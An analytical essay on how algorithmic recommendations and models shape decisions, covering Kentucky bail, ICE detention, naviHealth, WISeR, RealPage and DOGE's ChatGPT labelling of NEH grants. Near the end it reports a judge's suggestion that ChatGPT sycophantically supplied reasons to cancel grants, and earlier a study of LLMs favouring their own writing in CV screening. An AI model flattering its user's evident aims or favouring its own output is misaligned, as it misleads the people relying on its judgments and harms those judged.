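The estimates are less precise than the range of 30–40% suggests, because the range reflects uncertainty about how much the label matters but leaves out ordinary sampling error. High scores were rare, and the "before" period lasted less than three months because Kentucky had changed the checklist in March 2011. Albright dropped the offences for which the law had police issue citations instead of making arrests, since the mix of those cases would have changed, but the law ran to about 150 pages and some other provision could conceivably have mattered.

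The headline figure has also fallen across drafts. For marginal cases, it was 50% in Albright's March 2024 draft, 40% in the November 2024 version, and 30–40% in the April 2025 paper. McKay's explainer, which relies on a September 2024 draft, gives 50%. Albright's CV listed the paper as still under revision for a journal in December 2025.

### Is it really about blame?

Albright's results are good evidence that the recommendation changed decisions in some way other than by providing new information about defendants. They are weaker evidence that it did so by changing the blame officials faced, because the paper tests only one alternative explanation.

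A judge's decision depends on the ratio of c_d to c_m. That ratio rises from 0.10 to 0.20 if c_m falls from 10 to 5, or if c_d doubles from 1 to 2 while c_m stays at 10. A judge who worries less about blame would therefore make the same decisions as one who has come to regard jail as more harmful.

The second judge is plausible. The legislature passed the law after a large rise in the number of people behind bars. A judge might have concluded that jailing people before trial was more costly than she had realised, or that elected lawmakers were entitled to decide how often the state does it. She would then have followed the recommendation out of deference to the legislature, even if nobody could ever trace a mistake to her. The Kentucky data don't rule out this explanation.

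Effort might also have played a part. The law required a judge to give the officer a reason for setting money bail, which she hadn't needed to do before. The reason could be just a couple of words, but judges made these decisions in minutes, and one with no strong view may have chosen the option that required no explanation.

Albright cites officials' remarks to support the blame explanation. Judges in New York City routinely stated in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. This suggests that judges like to be shielded from blame, but they were describing an obligation, so their remarks are weak evidence of how much protection an optional recommendation gives. Her other examples are closer to the case of a recommendation. A district attorney in Milwaukee faced calls for removal over low bail for a person who later committed a lethal crime, and critics complained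 that the bail had been inconsistent with the risk assessment. A school therapist described how hard it would be to let someone go after a tool had rated them high risk.

She also cites a 2012 study of sentencing guidelines by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, who made use of officials' occasional errors in calculating the recommended sentence. The mistaken recommendations affected the sentences that judges imposed. No legislature had intended those numbers, but the judges presumably believed one had, so they could have been deferring to what they thought the legislature wanted.

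A sharper test would check whether the Kentucky recommendation had more effect where blame was more likely, perhaps among judges about to face voters or in counties where a released defendant had just made the news. If judges were simply deferring to the recommendation, there would be no obvious reason to expect a difference. Until someone runs that test, the more cautious wording in Albright's abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website seems about right. The abstract refers to recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions", while the April 2025 paper describes them as reducing judges' liability.

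### Judges before an election

Elections come close to testing whether the prospect of blame makes officials more likely to follow a recommendation. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied bail judges who ran in competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their release decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards.

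That pattern is hard to explain by what judges learn from the algorithm. If they had learned something useful in October, they would presumably still have known it in January. Deference to the tool's designer doesn't fit well either, because an approaching election gives a judge no new reason to respect the designer. The election does make a visible mistake more damaging to the judge, so c_m in Albright's formula rises for a few months and then falls.

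The pattern doesn't establish that the recommendation gave judges cover. A nervous judge might detain more high-risk defendants before an election even without an algorithm, simply to look tough. To tell the difference, researchers could check whether the same judges also became more willing to follow recommendations to release. That would show they were using the algorithm as cover, whereas if they became more willing to follow only the recommendations to detain, they were probably just being harsh.

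Angelova and colleagues found little change in misconduct despite the extra agreement, and they conclude that public scrutiny of this kind will not lead judges to use algorithms more effectively. In their earlier study, most judges predicted less accurately than the algorithm when they overrode it, so more agreement might have reduced misconduct. But a judge who follows advice to protect herself has no particular reason to follow it in the cases where it is most likely to be right.

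### Where the legislature drew the line

Kentucky's checklist ranked defendants by risk, but the legislature still had to choose the threshold for the recommendation.

About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk and so carried the recommendation for lenient bail. Before the law, judges had granted lenient bail in only 32% of cases. Albright calculates that the recommendation would have matched what judges were already doing if it had applied to scores below 4, but the legislature applied it to scores below 14. With a threshold of 2, the legislature would have been asking judges to become stricter. A validation study of the checklist would not help anyone choose between these thresholds.

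The choice matters more for bail than for a child protection hotline. A hotline has a limited number of social workers to send out, but a judge doesn't have to set money bail for any fixed share of defendants. A recommendation can therefore change how many defendants must pay to get out of jail, as well as which ones.

Adding the 15 points to the starting rate of 31% gives about 46%, so judges still demanded money from more than half of the defendants for whom the law recommended against it. On Albright's upper-bound estimate, the policy changed the outcome for roughly one in seven of these defendants, in the direction the legislature wanted, though a log of overrides would have made it look like a failure.

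A recommendation appeals to legislators who think judges jail people out of caution. They can't listen in on every call, but they can use a recommendation to take on some of the blame for releases that go wrong. McKay suggests that recommendations may be particularly useful where policymakers' goals and officials' incentives differ. Whether this is good depends on the policymakers' goal. Albright borrows the phrase "algorithmic social engineering" from Cowgill and Stevenson to describe recommendations that start from a prediction and then serve a policy.

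### A tool that stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used a tool's recommendations to discourage release. Its officers decide whether to detain immigrants or release them while their cases proceed, and a risk assessment tool advises them. The tool could recommend detention, recommend release or refer the decision to a supervisor. In 2017 the agency changed the tool so that it never recommended release.

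Immigration officers could still release people, but *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) reports that the share of decisions ending in release fell from around 10% to around 5%. Officers followed the tool's detention recommendations at only a slightly lower rate than before, and supervisors became more likely to overrule them when they released someone against the tool's advice.

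The supervisors make this case different from Kentucky. A bail judge who ignored the recommendation risked embarrassment months later, and only if the defendant did something wrong. An ICE officer who did the same faced a greater chance that a supervisor would immediately reverse the decision. Officers who expect a reversal may stop trying to depart from the recommendation, even if they don't fear public blame.

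Hausman treats the suddenness of the change as evidence that the tool caused it, because officers' attitudes would normally shift more gradually. But Albright points out that the agency changed the tool's predictions and recommendations at the same time, so some officers may have detained people because the new version rated them as more dangerous or more likely to abscond. A new administration that wanted more detention also took office in 2017. The halving of releases is therefore probably best read as the combined effect of these changes, and Kentucky remains the better evidence for what a recommendation does by itself.

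The ICE case is still useful because it shows how little a government has to change. ICE could remove an option from its own software, whereas Kentucky's threshold was in a statute that legislators had to vote on.

### Targets for agreeing with the model

An employer can go further and judge staff by how closely they follow a model. The best-known example is naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth. Its software, nH Predict, estimates how many days an older patient will need in a rehabilitation centre or nursing home after leaving hospital. In November 2023 the health news site STAT reported, from internal documents and interviews with former employees, that managers had set staff a target for the year of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the software's prediction.

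That target is very tight, since 1% of a predicted 20-day stay is less than five hours. Staff could meet it only by following the prediction almost exactly, or by balancing every patient who stayed longer than predicted against another who left earlier.

UnitedHealth has said that the tool is a guide for families and care providers and that the company doesn't use it to decide what the insurance covers. Patients' families dispute this in a lawsuit filed the same month, alleging that the company used the software to override doctors' judgment and disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the predictions. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract to proceed. At that stage a court assumes the allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a valid claim, so the ruling is not a finding that any of this happened.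 The evidence for the target itself is STAT's reporting.

A target of this kind penalises every departure from the recommendation, including those that turn out to be right. A case manager who is certain that a patient can't yet climb the stairs at home misses the target by just as much as one who has misread the file. Blame works differently. In Albright's formula, a judge who rejects a recommendation is penalised only if the case then goes wrong, so she can still reject it when she is confident.

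Following the software's predictions also makes the evidence of its accuracy unreliable. If staff end payment on the predicted day and the patient goes home because she can't afford to stay, the company's records will show an accurate prediction.

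## How models change the incentives of the people and firms around them

naviHealth's target put pressure on the company's own staff. Models also change how people outside an institution behave. Applicants who know that a model will judge them can change the information they give it. When a model's output sets a payment or a price, firms have a financial reason to organise their work around it.

### Buying books to get into school

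*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children whose parents own many books tend to do well at school. If a school chose its pupils by the number of books at home, parents who heard about the rule could buy books and leave them unread, because books are cheap. Strategic classification is the problem of sorting people by a rule when they can learn the rule and change their data in response.

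Hardt and colleagues treat this as a game with two moves. The institution publishes a rule f, which returns +1 for "accept" and −1 for "reject". An applicant whose true features are x then chooses the features y to present, so as to maximise

f(y) − c(x, y)

where c(x, y) is the cost of getting from x to y. Moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so a rejected applicant will change something only if the cheapest way to get accepted costs less than 2. The institution tries to accept the people who deserve it on their original features.

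Suppose, using invented numbers, that children with at least 100 books at home are the ones who would do well, that admission is worth 2 to a family, and that each extra book costs 0.05. A family will then buy up to 39 books to get its child in, since 40 would cost as much as admission is worth. If the school publishes a cut-off of 100, children from homes that started with only 61 books get in. If it publishes a cut-off of 139, families with 100 books will buy enough to reach it and families with 99 won't try, so the school admits exactly the children it wanted.

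But the higher cut-off means that every deserving family with between 100 and 138 books has to buy more just to show that it is deserving. And if a book costs a poor family 0.10, because money is tighter, that family will buy at most 19. It then has to start with at least 120 books, so the school turns away some of the poor children it should have admitted.

Hardt and colleagues prove that an institution can get close to the best achievable accuracy when costs have a fairly simple structure, as they do with books. They also show that finding a nearly optimal rule for general costs is computationally intractable. They tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even with a small amount of gaming and a wrong estimate of the spammers' costs. Accuracy still declined as gaming increased, as *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) notes.

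Many institutions respond by keeping the rule secret. Hardt and colleagues consider this fragile because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from who gets accepted. They acknowledge, however, that some classifiers may work well only if they are kept secret.

Some adaptation is welcome. *PAC Learning with Improvements* cites work by Kleinberg and Raghavan on people who can improve themselves as well as game the rule. If an employer's model rewards a bookkeeping certificate, more applicants will get one, which is good for the employer if the course teaches bookkeeping. But if a model rewards families for owning books, buying them does nothing for a child who never opens them.

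### When retraining settles

An institution that notices its applicants changing will probably retrain its model on the new data. The applicants then respond to the new model, and the data change again. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues studied what happens as this cycle repeats in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if using it changes what it is meant to predict.

Let θ stand for the model's parameters, and D(θ) for the data that arise when people respond to that model. At each step, the institution fits a new model to the data that the last one produced. The process has settled when the current model is already the best fit to the data it gives rise to. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining always reaches such a point if

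ε < γ / β

where

- ε is the sensitivity of the data, meaning how far D(θ) can move when θ changes by one unit;
- γ is the least curvature of the loss (the penalty for errors) as θ changes, so a high γ means that the data pin the model down firmly;
- β is the fastest rate at which the slope of the loss can change when the data or θ change, so a high β means that a small shift in the data can pull the fitted model a long way.

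Each round of retraining multiplies the model's distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks toward zero if this factor is below 1.

For example, an employer's model estimates how many keywords from a list the average CV contains, and ranks applicants by how far they exceed that benchmark, θ. With no model, CVs contain 6 keywords on average. Once applicants learn the benchmark, they add half a keyword for every keyword in it, so the average becomes 6 + 0.5θ. The employer fits θ by minimising ½(z − θ)², where z is the number of keywords in a CV. For this loss, γ and β both equal 1, so retraining settles if ε is below 1, as it is here, at 0.5. The table also shows applicants who respond more strongly, adding 1.2 keywords for each one in the benchmark.

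| | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| First benchmark | 6 | 6 |
| After one retraining | 9 | 13.2 |
| After two | 10.5 | 21.8 |
| After three | 11.25 | 32.2 |
| Eventually | 12 | grows without limit |

When the benchmark reaches 12, the model describes the CVs accurately and retraining changes nothing. The applicants are no more skilled than they were when their CVs had 6 keywords, but an employer who watched only the model's errors would think it was working well. If every applicant added the same number of keywords, the ranking would stay the same and they would only have wasted some effort. But if only some applicants knew about the keywords, the model would partly rank people by whether they knew.

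The condition is sufficient for retraining to settle, but not necessary. The model that retraining settles on may not be the best one available, since an institution that anticipated people's reactions might choose a different one. To check the condition, an employer would also have to estimate ε, for instance by changing the model and observing how applications change, and few employers have much reason to do this.

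### CVs written by the model that reads them

Applicants may be able to game an LLM screening system without meaning to, whereas gaming a keyword filter requires them to find out what the employer wants.

In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), Xu, Li and Jiang had LLMs write their own versions of text from human-written CVs, then asked LLMs to choose between the versions. The models tended to prefer their own writing to a human's, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring across 24 occupations, candidates who used the same LLM as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates with human-written CVs. At those rates, a 10% chance would rise to between 12.3% and 16%.

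These were simulations, and real employers usually look at more than a CV's wording. The result also depends heavily on how well the study controlled for quality, because if an LLM makes a CV clearer, some of the preference for it is reasonable. But simple changes aimed at stopping a model from recognising its own text reportedly cut the bias by more than half, which would be surprising if the models were only rewarding clarity.

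"Strategic Classification", by Hardt and colleagues, accounts for the effort people must make to change the features a classifier uses to judge them. AI models have reduced that effort to almost nothing for CVs. Anyone can have a polished CV in a minute, so polish no longer distinguishes candidates. The remaining advantage goes to people who happen to use the right AI product.

*AI use in CVs and interviews challenges recruiters' efforts to assess candidates* (2026), a BBC report republished by bdnews24, describes a survey of 155 large British graduate employers. Only 16% used AI in recruitment, though another 29% planned to start within a year, so most graduate applicants to these firms are not yet writing applications for AI to assess. The employers' more immediate problem is the number of applications, which averages 141 per graduate job. The energy company EDF closed its scheme early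 after receiving 12,000 in three weeks. The share of employers that had encountered or suspected misconduct involving AI rose from 85% to 92% in a year, but this includes suspected cases and doesn't measure how many candidates cheated.

In November 2026 the head of the British civil service, Cabinet Secretary Antonia Romeo, said that it must move away from personal statements, according to HeadTopics' *Civil Service Bans AI-Generated Applications and Reinstates Face-to-Face Interviews*. The concern was that the statements had lost their value as evidence, because applicants could use tools such as ChatGPT to produce hundreds of bland applications with minimal effort. Officials also plan to require in-person final interviews for the flagship recruitment schemes, which currently allow video. Despite the headline, these are mostly plans. *Civil service recruitment* (Markson, 2026) reported an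 earlier announcement that the service would scrap its "success profiles" in favour of a model emphasising skills and expertise.

Romeo's lecture, *Rewiring the State and the Future Civil Service* (2026), notes that the civil service's founding report of 1854 recommended recruiting by examination to replace a system based on personal connections. An in-person interview, like an examination, is hard to fake. But it costs more to run, and it rewards people who interview well, who may not be the ones who do the job well.

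### What Medicare pays for a refusal

Applicants respond to a model because they want a favourable decision, but a contractor that operates the model can benefit from an unfavourable one. In one American programme, the government wrote that incentive into the contract.

Traditional Medicare, the US public health insurance for people over 65 or with disabilities, has rarely made doctors ask permission before treating someone. On 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It applies to services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as epidural steroid injections for pain. A doctor can request approval in advance, or treat the patient first and have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays. One private technology company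 per state reviews the requests and claims with the help of AI. The pilot does not change what Medicare covers.

Medicare's regional contractors receive the cost of their reviews. WISeR's contractors receive a share of the money that Medicare doesn't spend. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out the calculation for each refused request:

Payment = benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

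The benchmark is Medicare's average recent spending when patients in that area received the service. The discount is the share of claims for the service that Medicare already refused as medically unnecessary in 2025. It is a rough attempt to exclude refusals that would have happened anyway and pay contractors only for their own influence. The quality multiplier is 100% for contractors that earn at least 85% of the available quality points, 95% for those that earn 60–84%, and 90% for the rest.

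If the benchmark is $1,000 and the discount 10%, a refusal earns a top-rated contractor $225. An approval earns nothing. Suppose that two contractors each handle 1,000 such requests (the case is invented, but the rates are CMS's):

| | Contractor A | Contractor B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals that qualify for payment | 200 | 250 |
| Share of quality points | 90% | 50% |
| Quality multiplier | 100% | 90% |
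| Payment per refusal | $225 | $202.50 |
| Total | $45,000 | $50,625 |

Contractor B does much worse on quality but earns more. Under this formula, a contractor that falls from the top quality band to the bottom can make up the lost income with about 11% more refusals.

CMS has other ways to restrain contractor B. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a licensed clinician must review every refusal, and CMS audits contractors' decisions. It can withhold payment or remove a contractor from the pilot. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with a clinician. The contractor pays for all those reviews but gets at most one payment per patient for a given service, and it loses that payment if a resubmission or appeal succeeds.

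Some of these deterrents make careless refusals expensive, but losing the payment on a reversal deters only refusals that somebody contests. If a patient gives up, or a doctor decides that the paperwork isn't worth it, the contractor keeps the money whether or not the refusal was right. A request submitted more than 120 days after the first decision counts as new, so approving it apparently doesn't cancel the payment for the original refusal. A contractor that wanted to maximise its income would therefore refuse the requests that doctors were least likely to pursue, though there is no public evidence that any contractor does this.

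Clinician review is the safeguard most directly relevant to AI. Cohere Health, the contractor in Texas, says it uses its technology to automate approvals and never to deny care, according to *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the pilot. Even if so, software that approves some requests automatically also determines which ones a clinician examines, and the company that sets the threshold for automatic approval earns nothing from approvals. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* describes critics who worry about automation bias among busy clinicians. The Allegheny call workers show that staff can catch a tool's mistakes, but those workers had no financial interest in the outcome.

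### WISeR's first months

The best evidence on results is a research letter by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, published in JAMA in October 2026. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that they compared the six states with the rest of the country, before the pilot and in its first six months. Epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to the earlier level, and the other targeted services fell by 19.5%. According to TechTarget, services that didn't need approval did not change significantly, so a general decline in treatment is an unlikely explanation.

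The study measures the effect of the whole pilot, so it can't isolate the effect of the AI. The Independent's *Medicare launches pilot program using AI to approve or deny treatment claims*, written by health economists, notes that patients generally get fewer services when insurers require prior approval. To measure what the AI added, CMS would need a comparison group of states or doctors that faced the same requirement but had their requests reviewed without AI. The totals also combine refused requests, delayed requests and requests that doctors never made. Neprash said it's not yet clear whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

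Delay was part of it early on. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes letters in which CMS confronted four of the six contractors within three months of the launch. New Jersey's contractor was supposed to issue initial decisions within three days, but it had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some of them 23 days old. Arizona's had sent no decision letters at all. Ohio's online portal missed two deadlines. CMS told the Washington contractor that its pattern of denials raised questions about whether it was following the programme's guidance. The New Jersey and Arizona companies mostly blamed a rushed start and said they had fixed most of the problems. In Texas, officials estimated that 62% of requests were approved on the first try, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered.

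The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained the letters by suing CMS. In the group's article on an earlier batch of records, *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) writes that the pilot has led to widespread delays and denials, with reports of patient harm. Hanson points out, however, that the letters do not establish that anyone lost medically necessary care. In a survey, 16 Washington hospitals reported that procedures they used to complete in about two weeks now took four to eight weeks just to get approved.

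A late approval earns the contractor nothing, so backlogs look more like incompetence than greed. The question about Washington's denials is more worrying, because one would expect a pattern of unjustified denials under the payment formula.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* in May 2026 that CMS should have submitted the notice launching WISeR to Congress. GAO reasoned that the notice imposes new requirements on doctors and could affect decisions on claims, so it "substantially affects the rights and obligations" of doctors and patients. CMS is right that coverage rules haven't changed, but a patient's chance of getting a service also depends on who checks the rules and how that checker is paid. In July, the Senate voted 50–46 against taking up a resolution to repeal the pilot.

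### Rents that landlords found easier to accept

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents for flats. The landlord's staff can charge something else, so formally the software only advises.

According to the complaint that the US Justice Department and several states filed in August 2024, staff could easily accept the recommended rent, and landlords could set the software to accept recommendations automatically within limits. Staff who rejected a recommendation had to give a business reason, and a RealPage pricing adviser could dispute it and take the matter to a more senior manager. Kentucky's judges could give a reason as short as "flight risk", but a leasing agent who thought the rent was too high might have to defend that view to her boss.

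ProPublica's 2022 investigation of the software quoted former RealPage employees as saying that landlords adopted as many as 90% of its suggestions. RealPage has disputed that landlords follow it so closely. Whichever account is right, an adoption rate doesn't measure how much the software changed rents.

The government's main allegation was that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential information, such as the rents on signed leases and how many flats were empty, and that the software used this to recommend rents to their rivals. It also alleged that some features favoured rent increases over reductions, and that RealPage had unlawfully monopolised the market for this kind of software. RealPage denied wrongdoing.

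Suppose a landlord has 100 flats and lets 95 of them at $1,500 a month, which brings in $142,500. If she alone raises the rent to $1,600, some tenants go elsewhere and she lets 88, for $140,800. If the building across the road raises its rents too, she lets 93, for $148,800. A recommendation to charge $1,600 is therefore good advice only if her competitors raise their rents too, which can happen without the landlords speaking to each other if they all get the same recommendation.

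Pricing software can raise rents without any coordination, by responding to higher demand. Calder-Wang and Kim, in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, found that buildings using the software raised rents more in booms and cut them more in busts than other buildings, roughly as a competent manager would. They also found evidence that rents were higher where more buildings used the software, and that prices fitted coordination better than independent competition. Their evidence comes from observed rents and depends on a model of how landlords compete, so it is less direct than an experiment.

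In November 2025 the Justice Department announced a proposed settlement with RealPage. Under its terms, the company's software may no longer use competitors' confidential data to recommend rents, though RealPage may still train its models on such data if it is at least 12 months old. RealPage must also remove or redesign features that held back price reductions or aligned the prices of competing users, and accept a court-appointed monitor. It paid no fine to the federal government and admitted no liability.

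The settlement changes what goes into RealPage's rent recommendations far more than it changes the reasons for following them. RealPage can still recommend rents, and its customers still want the software to raise their revenue. A leasing agent who would rather not argue with her manager has much the same reason to accept the recommended rent as before, though that rent should now depend less on nearby landlords' private rent data.

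### Letting a model design the incentives

WISeR and RealPage both use models inside incentives that people designed. Researchers have also had AI design the incentives themselves.

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020), in *The AI Economist*, built a small simulated economy in which artificial workers gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for income. Some workers are more skilled than others. A second AI system sets the income tax and shares the revenue out equally. Both learn by trial and error, the workers to increase their own welfare and the planner to increase

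equality × productivity

where productivity is total income, and equality runs from 0, when one worker has everything, to 1, when all have the same. With equality at 0.6 and total income of 1,000, the planner scores 600. It would prefer an economy with equality at 0.8 and an income of only 800, which scores 640. Many people would agree with that trade and many wouldn't, and no amount of training can tell the planner who is right.

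In the simulation, the AI's taxes scored 16% better than a well-known formula from the economist Emmanuel Saez. The workers also learned to game the tax by alternating between high and low incomes, and the planner had to learn while they did so, much as the institution in Hardt and colleagues' game has to allow for applicants' reactions. But when the researchers tried an AI-designed tax on human participants in a simplified version of the simulation, it did only about as well as Saez's formula on the same measure, though it did better on another measure that gives more weight to the poor.

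In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained an AI system to find which rule for sharing a common fund would win the most votes, instead of choosing a formula for fairness themselves. Groups of four people received unequal numbers of coins and could put some into the fund. The fund grew by 60%, and the rule then divided it among them. The researchers trained the system using simulated players modelled on how real people had played and voted.

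In a two-player example, one player contributes 5 of her 10 coins and the other contributes both of his 2 coins. The fund grows from 7 coins to 11.2. If the rule pays out in proportion to coins contributed, she gets 8 and he gets 3.2. If it pays out in proportion to the share of their coins each gave (50% and 100%), she gets about 3.7 and he gets 7.5. The AI's rule was closer to the second, and it gave very little to people who contributed less than about half of what they had. When new human players tried it alongside rival rules, a majority preferred it to an equal split and to payment in proportion to coins contributed.

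That result held up with real people, which makes it stronger evidence than the AI Economist's 16%. But the vote measures what most players liked after a short game for small stakes, and Koster and colleagues warn that a majority can vote for a rule that treats a minority badly. Players also couldn't hide coins, leave for another group or lobby the designers, which are all ways people respond to real taxes.

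The choice of objective can matter as much as the quality of the simulation. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) searched for combinations of policies to reduce harms from AI-generated media. They scored each combination by how much it seemed to reduce the harm, how much it would cost and how much ordinary people wanted it. The search selected a few cheap and popular policies when these criteria had equal weight, but many policies when reducing harm had more weight. An LLM trained to match laypeople's ratings judged the harm described in short stories about the future, so the scores measure how effective the policies would seem to people. Barnett and colleagues say so and offer the method as a starting point for deliberation. If a ministry paid agencies according to such scores, the agencies would probably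 favor policies that sounded reassuring in the stories.

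## Sorting grants and contracts with a prompt

An office that asks an LLM to sort documents can let its most important choice depend on one undefined word in the prompt, whereas a ministry that scores policies with a formula has to write the formula down. In 2025, US officials used ChatGPT to label humanities grants, then cancelled more than 1,400 of them. The same year, a programmer built an LLM tool to pick out contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs might cancel.

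### How a word becomes a rule

To label a document, an LLM takes the text and an instruction and produces an answer such as "yes" or "no". Suppose the instruction is "Does this project relate to sport?" and the project is a history of stadium architecture. A clerk might ask the manager what she meant, but an LLM that has to answer yes or no will usually just answer, based on the rest of the prompt and how people used those words in its training data. Across a thousand documents, those answers amount to a rule that nobody wrote or approved.

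Officials can read the list of words behind a keyword search and look up the threshold in a scoring tool. But an LLM's interpretation of a word isn't written down anywhere, so the practical way to learn it is to read many of the labels the LLM assigns.

The interpretation can matter more than the choice of model. Take 1,000 invented grants and the question of which ones relate to DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion):

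| What counts as relating to DEI | Grants labelled "yes" |
|---|---|
| The project runs a diversity programme | 50 |
| The above, or its subject is women or a minority group | 350 |
| Any of the above, or it promises to reach or include more people | 550 |

An office that intended the first meaning but got labels based on the third would flag eleven times as many grants as it wanted to. It could prevent this by defining the term, allowing the answer "unclear", and checking a sample of labels before using the rest.

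### From staff ratings to a ChatGPT prompt

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds scholarship, museums and archives. Judge Colleen McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what happened there, drawing on officials' emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with DEI, environmental justice and "gender ideology", as far as the law allowed. NEH staff went through the grants made since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable.

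On 12 March Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House unit set up to cut spending, met the agency's leaders. Neither had previous experience in government or grant-making. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants", "gay" and "melting pot", and sorted grants under the headings "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". On the day of the meeting, Cavanaugh sent the agency a list of 1,295 grants from the Biden years with about $322 million still unspent, which he said the government could presumably claw back.

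The agency handed over its staff's ratings the next day. Fox then used ChatGPT to find more grants to terminate among those that staff had rated "not applicable". He gave it each project's short description from the agency's spreadsheet. He and Cavanaugh didn't read the applications, the reviews or the projects' websites.

The prompt contained the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and instructions to respond factually in under 120 characters, starting with "Yes." or "No." followed by a brief explanation. Fox didn't define DEI, and he testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it.

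The words "at all" set a very low threshold. The prompt also asks for the label before the explanation. An LLM produces text in sequence, so unless it does some hidden reasoning first, the explanation can justify the label but can't have influenced it.

### The official who disagreed

Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations into a column headed "DEI Rationale", combined them with the staff ratings, and sent the result to Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman. According to McMahon, there is no evidence that Fox or Cavanaugh meaningfully checked the explanations. The government couldn't name any grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT.

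Nobody had told McDonald that the explanations came from ChatGPT, but on 1 April he objected, writing that DOGE should spare projects whose stated rationale showed no DEI component. He added that "it's your decision", and Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. Fox had told him the day before that they were "getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the claim was a tactic to speed things up.

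DOGE sent the termination notices between 1 and 3 April, from an email address outside the agency's usual channels, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. McMahon found that DOGE made the decisions and that McDonald had only let it use his name. The Free Speech Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, instead describes McDonald as cancelling the grants based on information from subordinates.

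A version of the notice that she reproduces mentions the President's agenda and the agency's changed priorities, but gives no reason specific to the project. A scholar who received it couldn't have known that ChatGPT had labelled her work, so she couldn't have challenged the label. In court, the government first produced 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. The prompt came to light only after McMahon ordered the government to produce more.

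DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation, and only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived. Accounts of the case attach a figure of 97% to different things, but it matches the share of those grants that DOGE listed for cancellation (1,477 out of 1,517), not the share that ChatGPT labelled as DEI. McMahon puts the number identified as DEI and terminated on that basis alone at 1,057, or about 70% of the same total.

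### What ChatGPT counted as DEI

The labels make it possible to work out, roughly, what rule the prompt had created. It seems to have been several rules at once:

| Project | Reason ChatGPT gave | What seems to have counted |
|---|---|---|
| Documentary on the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans after the Civil War | The event affected Black civil rights | A minority group as the subject |
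| New pavilion at a whaling museum | The experience would be "inclusive" | A word in the description |
| Digital copies of Boston Pops concerts from 1958 to 1979 | Sharing "valuable cultural heritage" | Public access to culture |
| Edition of surviving Roman laws | It helps people understand Roman history and law | Hard to say |

Small differences in a description could also decide the label. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a discussion series about Chinese American veterans and "No" for a programme in which veterans and other people in West Texas would read books about war. Both projects involved veterans, but only the first description named an ethnic group.

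The first row of the table is the most troubling, given NEH's founding law. Congress told the agency to support work that reflects American diversity, including the culture of minority and tribal communities. A prompt that flags any project about a minority group will therefore flag many projects for being the kind of work Congress told NEH to support.

McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred that the officials wanted reasons to cancel grants and so supplied them. That would be sycophancy, a model's tendency to favour the view its user appears to hold. This is plausible, but the words "at all" in the prompt could explain most of the generous labelling without it. Her explanation also relies on the officials' repeated requests, which could have influenced ChatGPT only if it had access to the earlier ones. Someone could test the idea by submitting the same descriptions again, sometimes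 adding that the user hopes to keep the grant. If that addition changed the labels, sycophancy would be the better explanation.

### "The devil made me do it"

On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled against the government on three grounds. DOGE had no legal authority to terminate the agency's grants. The terminations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, because DOGE targeted projects for the viewpoint it thought they expressed and for their association with the Biden administration. They also violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because DOGE used race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to select which grants to terminate.

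The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. McMahon compared this to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it." DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers, so the classifications were the government's own. Fox also testified that he did nothing to ensure that ChatGPT wouldn't discriminate by race when identifying DEI. He agreed with its label for the Colfax documentary, saying the film focused on "a singular race".

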